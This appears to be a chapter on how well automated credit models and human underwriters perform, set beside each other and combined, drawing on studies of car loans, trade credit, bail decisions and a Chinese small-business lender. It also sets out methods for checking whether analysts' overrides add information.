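The pandemic of 2020 changed borrowers' circumstances within weeks. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used this change to compare automated with manual underwriting of American car loans. The data come from loan-by-loan reports that issuers of public car-loan bonds must file every month, and they record whether a machine or a person underwrote each loan. They cover about 4.45 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022, of which machines underwrote 84%.

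At lenders that use both automated and human underwriting, an automated system approves some applications, rejects others and sends the rest to an analyst. Because analysts get the harder cases, simply comparing default rates would be unfair to them. Khoei found two lenders whose use of automation jumps at particular credit scores. At Nissan's finance company, the chance of automated underwriting rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rises by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, but is more likely to get a human underwriter. Khoei used 179,968 loans to compare defaults just above and just below these cutoffs, and measured how the difference changed once the pandemic began.

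Before the pandemic, automated and manual assessment performed about equally well near the cutoffs, whereas a randomised comparison of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams had favoured automation overall. Khoei estimates that afterwards, relative to manual loans, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data.

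These effects are too large to hold for automated loans in general. Only 2.7% of the loans near the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months, and more than a third of those made after the pandemic began were automated. If the default rate had been 14.3 points higher on all the automated loans, that by itself would have pushed the rate on the later loans to almost 5%, but the actual rate was lower than before the pandemic.

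The estimates are large because of the method. With Khoei's controls, crossing a cutoff after the pandemic began changed the chance of automation by only about 5.6 percentage points. The method in effect divides the difference in defaults by that share, so a difference of 0.8 points becomes 14.3. The division enlarges any error too, and the result applies only to borrowers for whom the side of the cutoff determined whether the decision was automated. Khoei's test statistics imply a plausible range of roughly 2.5 to 26 points for the 36-month figure, and the 12-month figure is significant only at the 10% level. The same method implies that automated loans grew almost 70% larger relative to manual ones, which is hard to believe of borrowers buying similar cars.

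Khoei's comparison of whole lenders gives more believable numbers. Default rates at lenders that automate everything rose by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.6 points at 36 months, relative to lenders using both methods. Borrowers with below-median credit scores accounted for most of the change.

But default rates fell overall in this period, as the government sent households money and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of loans at the mixed lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 0.4% at the fully automated ones. The averages in Khoei's tables imply a rate of about 0.5% across all lenders for loans made afterwards. The mixed lenders started with a much higher default rate, so the gap between the groups could have closed without any model getting worse. Khoei controls for borrowers' incomes and credit scores in each period, which makes this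 explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Khoei believes underwriters recognised that government help had inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off, which the models could not detect. Manual loans did become smaller than automated ones and covered less of the car's value, as one would expect if underwriters had grown cautious. But the data don't record the underwriters' reasoning, and automated loans also became more expensive, which may have caused some of the defaults.

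The findings of *When Models Fail* (2025) also changed between drafts. In the July version, which covered only three quarters after the pandemic began, automation outperformed people before the pandemic, and loan terms did not change. In the September version, automation had no such advantage, and loan terms changed markedly. The study provides some evidence that human underwriters coped better with the shock, but its estimates of how much better are too fragile for a lender to base plans on.

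A lender that stops trusting its model can also lend less. Khoei cites research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online small-business lenders, which reduced or halted lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable. Lending less avoids bad approvals, but it also turns away firms that would have repaid. Lenders could hardly send every file to a person instead, because trained underwriters were scarce and new ones take a long time to learn the work.

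### Recognising a borrower the model was not built for

This problem can arise in an ordinary year, with a single borrower. To check for it, the analyst can start with the developer's description of the training data, which should state the years covered, the kinds of borrower included and the range of each input. If the bakery's sales are twice those of the largest firm in the data, its PD is an extrapolation, even though the software displays it like any other PD.

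A borrower can also be unusual because of a combination of facts that are each ordinary. Many firms are two years old and many have no debt, but very few two-year-old firms with no debt may want to borrow 500,000 dollars. The lender's software can count the past loans that closely resemble a new one. If it finds 1,000 and 40 of them defaulted, a PD of 4% is well supported. If it finds only 40 and none defaulted, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, which is above the 6.25% at which the bakery loan stops being worth making. The 7.5% comes from a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by n when none of n loans defaulted.

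Searching for similar loans won't help when a familiar fact now means something different. In 2020, a clean payment record could mean that a borrower had money, or that the lender had let him skip payments. The analyst needs to ask what produced the borrower's figures, and whether the same cause produced similar figures in the training data. A bakery's accounts might show a healthy profit, earned while it bought electricity at a fixed price that runs out in March. If the price of electricity then doubles, last year's profit will predict next year's much less well than it did for the bakeries in the training data.

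An analyst who has worked only in good years lacks experience of recessions, just as a model trained on those years lacks data on them. Analysts may also mistake an unfamiliar business for a risky one, though some unusual borrowers are safer than they look. Khoei gives the example of a borrower whose finances have recovered from a bankruptcy but whose credit score is still low, because the bankruptcy can stay on his record for seven to ten years.

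If she can't narrow the estimate, she can look for terms on which the lender can expect a profit across the whole plausible range. Suppose she thinks the bakery's PD could be as high as 10%. With the building as security, the lender would recover $350,000 of a $500,000 loan after a default. At a PD of 10%, it would expect to lose $1,500 overall. If she cuts the loan to $450,000 and the building still brings in $350,000, the lender can expect to earn $2,150 even at that PD.

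## How to tell whether an analyst adds anything to the model

An analyst who raises the bakery's PD from 4% to 10% may have information that the model doesn't use, or she may be counting an overdraft that is already reflected in the model's score. Her information improves the estimate only if it still predicts default among borrowers with the same score.

Suppose the bakery's packaging supplier tells her that the bakery has started to pay late. At her bank, 30% of firms that went on to default had been paying suppliers late, compared with 10% of firms that repaid, so the news is three times as likely for a future defaulter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds of default by this ratio:

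odds after the news = odds before the news × (chance of the news for a defaulter ÷ chance of the news for a repayer)

A PD of 4% means odds of default of 1 to 24. Tripling those odds gives 1 to 8, or a PD of 11.1%. The expected loss rises from $9,000 to $25,000. The lender would now expect a net loss of about $11,700 on the deal, so the analyst recommends refusal.

However, the model has already used the bakery's overdraft, and a firm that is short of cash tends to run up its overdraft and pay its suppliers late at the same time. Among firms with the bakery's score, perhaps 24% of future defaulters and 20% of repayers pay late. The ratio is only 1.2, so the odds become 1 to 20 and the PD is 4.8%. The lender still expects to earn about $3,600. An analyst who uses 3 instead of 1.2 counts the same cash shortage twice and turns down a profitable loan. On these terms, the news should change the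 decision only if the ratio, after allowing for the score, is at least 1.6.

An analyst will rarely have such percentages, but she can ask herself how many firms with this score would show the same sign and still repay. For the late payments, the answer is probably quite a few. The hotel contract is different because the file contains no other evidence of it.

Credit data overlap considerably even before an analyst adds to them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a measure called information value to show how well each part of a credit record separates defaulters from repayers. In simulated records, the parts added up to 4.56 when measured one at a time, but the whole record scored only 2.51. Card balances, missed payments, applications for new credit and instalment debt all reflected the same financial stress. In data on home equity credit lines,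 the corresponding figures were 1.83 and 1.32. Unlike an analyst who tallies the bad signs in a file, a fitted model allows for much of this overlap because it sets all the weights together.

### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

An analyst can make the same mistake with the model's recommendation. If she thinks the bakery is risky and the model also rates it as risky, she may feel doubly sure, even though both assessments relied on the same bank statements. Economists call this correlation neglect: treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source.

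In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when this makes an AI system's advice harmful. In their model, there is a large pool of small clues about the truth, and the person and the AI system each see some of the clues and average them. The overlap is the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has.

Suppose an analyst has ten equally informative clues about a borrower, and the AI system uses five, four of which she already has, so the overlap is 0.8. Suppose too that general knowledge about such borrowers is as informative as her ten clues. By the paper's formulas, the AI system's estimate reduces her average squared error by about 1.4% if she allows for the overlap. The gain is small because she sees a single estimate and can't pick out the one new clue. If she ignores the overlap, her error is about 5.6% higher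 than it would be without the AI system.

Amin and colleagues show that when the overlap between the analyst's evidence and the AI system's is below one half, the system's advice helps her even if she double counts the shared evidence. Above one half, double counting makes the advice harmful unless the AI system is accurate enough. When the overlap is very high, the lender does best to use either the analyst or the AI system alone, whichever is better. If the AI system keeps improving and the analyst keeps double counting, the system alone eventually does better than the two together at any level of overlap. An analyst who combined the evidence correctly would never reach that point, because she could always add what the AI system lacks.

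A second, independent piece of evidence can add far more than it seems to. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one alarm and 83.1% after two, provided that the doctor and the AI worked from different evidence. If both had read the same X-ray, the second alarm would add little.

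In the paper's model, an AI system's overlap with the analyst stays about the same when the system gets better at reading the same kinds of document. The analyst can reduce the overlap by spending less time on the accounts and more with the borrower's customers. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and doesn't measure overlap in real workplaces, which is left to later research, so a lender can't look up its own figure.

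### Good overrides and bad ones

Even an analyst with useful knowledge can make decisions worse by overriding too often. Suppose the model makes 60 errors in 1,000 files, counting both bad approvals and wrongful rejections. The analyst corrects 24 of them, or 40%, which is a good record because some of the 60 are bad luck that no review could catch. She also overrides the model on 2% of the 940 files it got right, adding about 19 errors. The lender ends up with 55 errors instead of 60, before paying for her time. If she had wrongly overridden 3% of those files, she would have added 28 errors and the total would have been 64, more than the model makes alone.

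A better model is harder for the analyst to improve on. If the model makes only 30 errors, the same analyst corrects 12 of them but still changes about 19 correct decisions to wrong ones. Her judgment is no worse than before, but she has fewer errors to correct because more of the model's decisions are already right, and she can still get those wrong.

These counts treat all errors as equal, but on the bakery's terms a bad approval costs $225,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $15,000. If the analyst's 24 corrections all turn wrongful rejections into approvals, they earn $360,000. She would lose more than that, $450,000, if she also turned two correct rejections into bad approvals. If her corrections all stop bad approvals, they save $5.4 million, and she would have to turn away 360 good borrowers to lose that much.

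*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how bail judges in a large American city override an algorithm that recommends whether to release or jail defendants before trial. It compares the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Holding the share fixed matters for lenders too, because an analyst who approves only the safest-looking half of her files will have few defaults even if she has no special insight.

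Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar years of experience to the others and overrode it at similar rates, so a manager could not have identified them by counting overrides.

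The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant, out on release, was arrested for a serious violent crime. A credit analyst who has just seen one café fail may be similarly hard on the next café that applies. Credit analysts can spend days collecting evidence on a large loan, so the share who beat the model could be quite different from the 10% found among judges.

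### The borrowers whose outcome nobody sees

To count errors, a lender needs to know whether each applicant would have repaid, but it can't observe this for the applicants it refused. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose the model approves 1,000 applications, the analyst refuses 50 of them, and 30 of the other 950 default, a rate of 3.2%. If the lender had followed the model, between 30 and 80 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, or 3% to 8%, depending on how many of the 50 would have repaid. That range includes rates above and below 3.2%, so the lender can't tell from its records whether the analyst helped.

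*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result in general form. When the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, the data alone only partly determine how the algorithm would perform. The paper gets a single answer by assuming, among other things, that people with the same recorded facts have the same risk whether or not the decision-maker selected them. For a lender, that would mean assuming that its analysts know nothing beyond the file, which is what the lender wants to test.

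Missing outcomes also distort the model's estimates. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on cases that people selected estimates the risk among those cases, which may differ from the risk among all cases. Suppose half the young firms that apply are well run, with a PD of 3%, and half are badly run, with a PD of 15%. If loan officers have always met the owners and approved only the well-run firms, a model trained on those loans will put the PD of young firms at 3%. That estimate will be accurate for the loans the officers approve, so their meetings will look unnecessary. But if the lender drops the meetings and relies on the model, it will approve badly run firms too, and 9% of the young firms will default.

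D'Amour (2025) argues in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation is difficult because the data come from the same decision system one wants to improve. A lender can get better data by changing how it assigns and decides some of its files.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

One remedy is to assign files to analysts at random. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used nearly random assignment in New York City, where the judge who heard a bail case depended mostly on who was working that day. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, using data on defendants whom judges had released.

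The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower. Because the two groups heard similar cases, the researchers could start with the defendants the most lenient judges released, whose later behaviour they knew. The algorithm then selected the riskiest of these defendants to detain until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. The researchers therefore never had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

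The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the lenient ones. The algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 20.1% with the same number of people in jail. All of its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only about a third of the judges'.

Suppose a lender gives two analysts 1,000 random files each. One approves 800, of which 40 default, and the other approves 700, of which 30 default. The lender then removes the 100 loans with the model's highest PDs from the lenient analyst's 800. Removing 100 at random would leave about 35 defaults among the other 700. If 24 remain, the model would have been a better guide than the strict analyst to which loans to refuse. If 34 remain, the strict analyst did better than the model.

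The comparison assumes that the lenient analyst is no better than the strict one at noticing things outside the file. If she is better, the model gets credit for her skill. The lender also has to assign files at random within each type of loan. If it gives the hardest files to its best analysts, as managers naturally do, their loans will default more often for that reason alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts. The imitation outperformed the real judges, so whatever else influenced them was mostly noise. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges in their study outperformed such an imitation, while the weaker ones did worse. A lender could run the same comparison on its analysts, since Harding and Vasconcelos have shown that an algorithm can imitate credit managers closely. An analyst who does no better than her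 imitation is probably adding nothing from outside the file.

### Lending to a few refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. The cost depends on the size of the loans. At a PD of 10% and on the bakery's original terms, the lender expects to lose $9,000 on each $500,000 loan, so a sample of 100 would cost $900,000. A hundred consumer loans of $5,000 on similar terms would cost only $9,000. A sample of 100 would still give only a rough result, because luck alone could produce anything from about 4 to 16 defaults.

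To judge its analysts, the lender should lend to a sample of the applicants whom the model approved and the analyst refused. They are cheaper to test than applicants whom both would refuse, because the lender expects to make a profit on them if the model is right. It should still leave out anyone who has sent false documents or plainly can't afford the payments.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), a study of how employers screen résumés, sets out a formal model in which learning algorithms benefit from experiments. Inconsistent human decisions can provide some of the same benefit. When one analyst approves a borrower whom her colleague would have refused, the lender learns something about borrowers of that kind. If all its analysts always refuse such borrowers, an algorithm trained on the lender's records has no data that could show the refusals were wrong.

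### Can she tell identical files apart?

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a person has information that no algorithm could get from the recorded data. To use it, a lender would go through its past loans and form as many pairs as it could of borrowers whose files match on the model's inputs. For each borrower, it would need the PD the analyst wrote down at the time and whether the borrower defaulted.

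The lender then tosses a coin for each pair and swaps the analyst's two PDs if it lands heads. If she knew nothing beyond the file, her higher PD was no more likely to belong to the borrower who defaulted than to the other one, so the swapped PDs should fit the outcomes about as well as her real ones. The lender measures the fit by adding up the squared gaps between PDs and outcomes, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. It repeats the coin tosses 1,000 times. If the swapped PDs fit as well as hers in only a few of those rounds, she very probably knew something that wasn't in the file.

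Most pairs of loans provide no evidence, because both borrowers repay. At a PD of 4%, only about 77 pairs in 1,000 contain one default and one repayment. If the analyst gave the higher PD to the defaulter in 50 of those 77, she would do that well by chance less than 1% of the time. She has to write down a PD for each loan, because if she only writes "approve", her judgment will be the same for both borrowers in most pairs.

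Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard score estimated the patient's risk from nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. The doctors were clearly using information beyond those facts. For example, they could ask whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

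Yet the doctors were right about only 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. The doctors were cautious and admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients needed admission. As a result, they missed almost nobody who needed care, whereas the rule missed about a quarter of those patients. A hospital that compared accuracy alone might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost their knowledge. Similarly, a credit analyst who sets all her PDs too high may still know which of two similar bakeries is in trouble. The lender can keep her ranking of borrowers and lower her PDs to correct the bias.

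If the model uses hundreds of inputs, few files will match closely. The lender can instead pair borrowers with the same score, but this is a weaker test, because an analyst could pass it by using the recorded facts better than the model does. In that case, a better model might replace her.

The test can also mislead when the analyst's decision changes the outcome. If she expects the bakery to struggle and cuts the loan, the smaller payments may save it, and her warning will look mistaken. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, adapts the test to such cases by checking whether the adviser's actions predict how a student does, after allowing for the recorded data. A lender could use the loan terms in place of the adviser's actions. A positive result would suggest that analysts were using information outside the file to set the terms, but it wouldn't prove that the terms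 helped.

Selective labels are still a problem. The hospitals could see whether a patient they had sent home came back within 30 days, but a lender sees repayment only on loans it granted, so it can use only pairs in which it granted both loans. An analyst can also pass the test and still lose the lender money if she ranks borrowers well but overrides the model too often.

### An override log

A lender can keep a short log of most of the data these methods need. The example continues the case where the packaging supplier's news had a ratio of 1.2.

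| When | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the analyst sees the score | How the lender assigned the file; her own PD and decision; the facts behind them | Random; 7%, refuse; pays packaging supplier late |
| After she sees it | The model's version and PD; any input she corrects and the new PD; which of her facts the model already reflects; her revised PD | Version 3, 4%; no corrections; late payment partly reflected in the overdraft; 4.8% |
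| At the decision | Approval or refusal; amount, price and security; the reason for any override | Approve $500,000 at a 3% margin, no security; no override |
| A year later | Whether the borrower defaulted; whether the recorded facts proved true | No default; supplier now paid on time |

The analyst should fill in the first row before she reads the score or a drafted recommendation, because afterwards nobody can separate her view from the model's. She should do this for every file she reviews or for a random sample of them. If the log covers only overrides, the lender can't see how she judged the files where she agreed with the model.

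After a year, the lender can group the loans by how far the analyst moved the model's probability of default (PD). Suppose it granted 200 loans to which the model gave a PD of 4% and she gave 11%. The model's figure implies 8 defaults and hers implies 22. If 20 borrowers defaulted, she was probably right, and if 9 did, the model probably was. About 13 defaults would suggest that she had information the model lacked but counted part of it twice. The lender should compare loans on similar terms, since she may have asked for smaller loans where she was worried.

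The lender can also compare her first PDs with her revised ones. If the first set predicted default better, she is giving up useful knowledge when she sees the score. For files in which she corrected an input, the lender can check whether the PD predicted default better after the correction. Without this check, the evaluation would leave out work like finding the insurance payment.

It will take longer to judge one analyst than the whole team. If she approves 100 borrowers against the model's advice and their average probability of default (PD) is 8%, chance alone could put the number of defaults anywhere from about 3 to 13. With large corporate loans at a PD of 1%, 100 approvals might produce a single default. For these loans, the lender can learn more by checking whether the facts she cited proved true. If she wrote that a café chain was about to start doing its own baking, the lender will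 know within a year whether it did.

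## What happens when loan officers adjust the model's recommendation

Researchers have run evaluations like these at real lenders. People did worse than the model when researchers compared the two, but in some settings they improved the model's recommendations when allowed to change them.

### Officers against a model

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As the loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

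A tie between the model and the underwriter on simple loans still favors automating them, because it saves the underwriter's time. The result for complex loans is more awkward for lenders, because they prefer to send those loans to a person.

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines why loan officers do worse than models. It uses data from a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to small businesses between 2011 and 2015, averaging about 55,000 yuan (8,000 dollars). All borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend. The lender had no scoring model. Its officers worked at head office, where they read each borrower's recorded details and phoned the borrower if they wanted to know more. The lender's system assigned borrowers to officers at random, so differences between officers didn't come from differences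 in their borrowers.

Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment from the recorded facts. On the remaining loans, a rule based on the model gave larger amounts to borrowers who were more likely to repay. Liu estimates that the rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

The officers used too few of the facts. Liu found 147 variables that helped to predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56. They also put the facts together more simply than the model, which could take combinations of facts into account. A weighted sum, like the points on a scorecard, accounts for nearly 90% of the variation in how officers used the recorded facts, but only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions.

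Officers also overreacted to very bad numbers in borrowers' accounts, cutting those borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such number, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. By Bayes' rule, having one should by itself multiply the odds of default by about 1.8, which would raise a 4% probability of default to 6.9%.

Yet these officers knew things that the model didn't. Liu trained a separate model to imitate how each officer used the recorded facts, and treated whatever that model couldn't explain as soft information. This unexplained part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Although striking figures distorted officers' judgment, officers also gathered more soft information after seeing them, probably because a sudden jump in cash flow gives them something to ask about. A lender could keep this advantage by having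 a model weigh the figures and having officers call the borrowers whose figures look odd.

### Suppliers with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment that gave some lenders more freedom to depart from a model and compared them with lenders that got no extra freedom. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let customers pay for goods after delivery, without interest. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that pools suppliers' payment records. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late, and the service turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line.

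Before the experiment, many suppliers' credit staff had limited room to depart from the recommended credit line, because their employers required the Credit2B report in the loan paperwork. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended line, which they could move up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

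Before some suppliers got the slider, the amount lent in both groups differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average. This gap then widened by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than in the other group. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved money towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

The suppliers' notes give an idea of what they knew. One supplier had heard that a customer had lost its own largest customer, and similar news about the café chain would matter to the bakery. Suppliers had written at least one such comment about 18% of the customers whose credit they adjusted most, compared with 6% of those whose credit they adjusted least.

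Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The benefit was concentrated in private firms that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Costello and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups for listed companies or for private firms that did use social media. They suggest the model already made good use of what these firms reveal in public. Another possible explanation is that firms with no online presence tend to be small and local, and their suppliers know them unusually well.

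For customers who bought from many competing suppliers, the slider was associated with more late payment, but orders rose at the suppliers that had it. The paper reports the extra rise as 68%, although its estimate, interpreted exactly, implies that orders nearly doubled. The plausible range is about 4% to 270%, so orders probably rose, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Accepting more late payments may have been worthwhile. Suppose a supplier sells goods for $10,000 that cost it $7,000. It gains $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if the customer never does, so the sale is worth making if the chance of non-payment is below 30%, compared with 6.25% for the bakery loan. A model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for the profit on the sale, which the supplier's staff had good reason to consider.

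The experiment has some limits. Two months is a short time, and a customer who pays a few weeks late hasn't defaulted by a bank's definition. Both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Credit2B didn't record how suppliers moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer it from the amounts lent. They also hadn't registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. A later computer search picked out similar types, but it showed only where suppliers had adjusted most, not whether those adjustments helped. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

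### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender in Zhejiang province, China, whose process is close to the one in the bakery example. Its clients typically want to borrow several hundred thousand yuan for a small business. Loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. The system refused so many applicants that the lender struggled to grow. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final decision.

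The AI system draws on more than 20,000 variables, including some from the central bank's credit registry and some bought from outside firms. Its report recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, who took the application. After the meeting, the loan officer decides and records the reasons.

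The study covers 18,490 loans that roughly two dozen officers approved in 2024. The AI system had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers approved larger loans than it recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average versus 127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% versus 18.2%) and with longer terms (25 months versus 17).

To find out whether these changes made money, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI system's terms. In their worked example, the system recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same dates. That loan would have earned more per yuan because of its higher rate, but only 3,491 yuan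 in total because it was smaller. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

In the April 2026 draft, the officers' changes raised profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent. The standard deviation was 6.164%, about 30 times the average, and the changes reduced profit in about 43% of loans. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 1,000 yuan (150 dollars) more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI system's terms.

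These profits don't deduct the officers' pay. The gain on each approved loan would have to cover the interview, the paperwork, and the time officers spent on people they turned down. The calculation also discounts later payments at Shanghai's interbank lending rate. If the lender's funding costs more than that, as seems likely, the officers' larger loans were less profitable than they appear.

### How the average depends on assumptions

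The December 2025 draft reported the opposite result from the same loans. It put the officers' average contribution at −0.495%, so they seemed to be losing the lender money. Their actual profit was 13,153 yuan per loan in both drafts, but the AI system's estimated profit fell from 13,377 yuan to 12,109.

The two drafts assume different interest rates for borrowers whom the AI system recommended refusing. The system suggests terms even when it recommends refusal, and the December draft used its suggested rate, which was high. The April draft used the average rate on the previous month's loans, on the reasoning that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else. With 18,490 loans, chance alone would normally move the average by no more than about 0.1 percentage points in either direction, but the choice of interest rate moved it by 0.7 points.

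Neither rate fixes the underlying problem, which is that both drafts use the borrower's actual repayment record even when the AI system recommended refusal. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan but suggests 100,000 yuan if the lender decides to lend anyway. The officer lends 200,000, the borrower defaults, and the lender loses 80,000. The calculation assigns the system a loss of about 40,000 yuan, although a lender that followed its advice would have lost nothing. If the borrower repays, the calculation credits the system with a profit that the lender would not have earned by refusing the loan. The calculation therefore understates both the harm of bad overrides and the benefit of good ones. Officers lent against a recommendation to refuse in 61% of the loans.

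The calculation has a similar problem with borrowers whom the AI system would have accepted. It assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI system's smaller one. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the "most troubling" of the assumptions. A borrower may be able to repay a loan of 100,000 yuan but default on one of 200,000. In that case the officer's decision to lend more caused the whole loss, but the calculation assumes that about half of it would have happened anyway, so it understates the officer's worst mistakes the most.

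The error could also go in the opposite direction, because the officers gave borrowers more time to repay. A borrower who drew the full limit and repaid in equal monthly instalments would pay about 7,600 yuan a month on the officers' average terms and about 8,700 on the AI system's, even though the officers' loan was larger. Some borrowers may have kept up their payments only because an officer had lowered them.

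Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 15,513 loans whose borrowers had never been 10 days late, and most of the patterns they had found earlier still appeared. But this sample excludes the defaults, which are the cases in dispute. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment varies with a loan's amount, rate and term, then using that estimate to predict late payment under the AI system's terms. The lender could test this more directly by lending on those terms to a random sample of applicants.

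The study also includes only loans that officers approved. If an officer met an applicant whom the AI system had accepted and refused him because he didn't believe his story, the lender may have avoided a bad loan, but the case isn't in the data. This is known as the selective labels problem. Liu wants the researchers to report how common such refusals were. If they were under 5% of applications, the gap would matter little, but at 20% to 30% the results would need stronger caveats.

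The lender had hired the officers because the AI system was refusing too many people. It could also have raised approvals by lowering the system's cutoff, which wouldn't have taken half an hour of anyone's time. The study doesn't compare these two options, so even a reliable positive average wouldn't prove that the lender needed its officers back.

### Which adjustments did better

The study is more useful for comparing the officers' adjustments with one another. Most of these comparisons changed little when Chen and colleagues went back to the interest rate in the December draft. They had assistants sort 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, then trained a language model on the results to sort the rest. They also looked for signs that an officer had a reason to be lenient, distrusted the AI system or was tired.

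The table gives their estimates of how much higher or lower the officer's contribution was when a loan had a given feature, in percentage points of the amount lent. An asterisk marks an estimate that chance could easily explain.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
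| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
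| Officer behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI system had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

The comments that accompanied better adjustments covered things an analyst might ask the bakery's owner. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had grown because he was renovating his home, and that the work was now finished. A note about family support was associated with an extra 460 yuan of profit on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

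These gains may be somewhat overstated. An officer who hears a weak explanation will often refuse the loan, and refused loans aren't in the data. As Liu points out, the remaining comments are mostly favourable, so part of their apparent value may come from the officers' decisions about whom to approve.

The Chinese officers made much worse adjustments when they came from the same province as the borrower, whereas local mortgage officers in America made better decisions than remote ones. The difference is probably because the Chinese officers all worked at head office. An officer who grew up in the same province may feel some loyalty to the borrower without knowing whether the main employer in the borrower's town is about to close. Officers made better adjustments for referred borrowers, perhaps because someone who vouches for a friend risks his own reputation.

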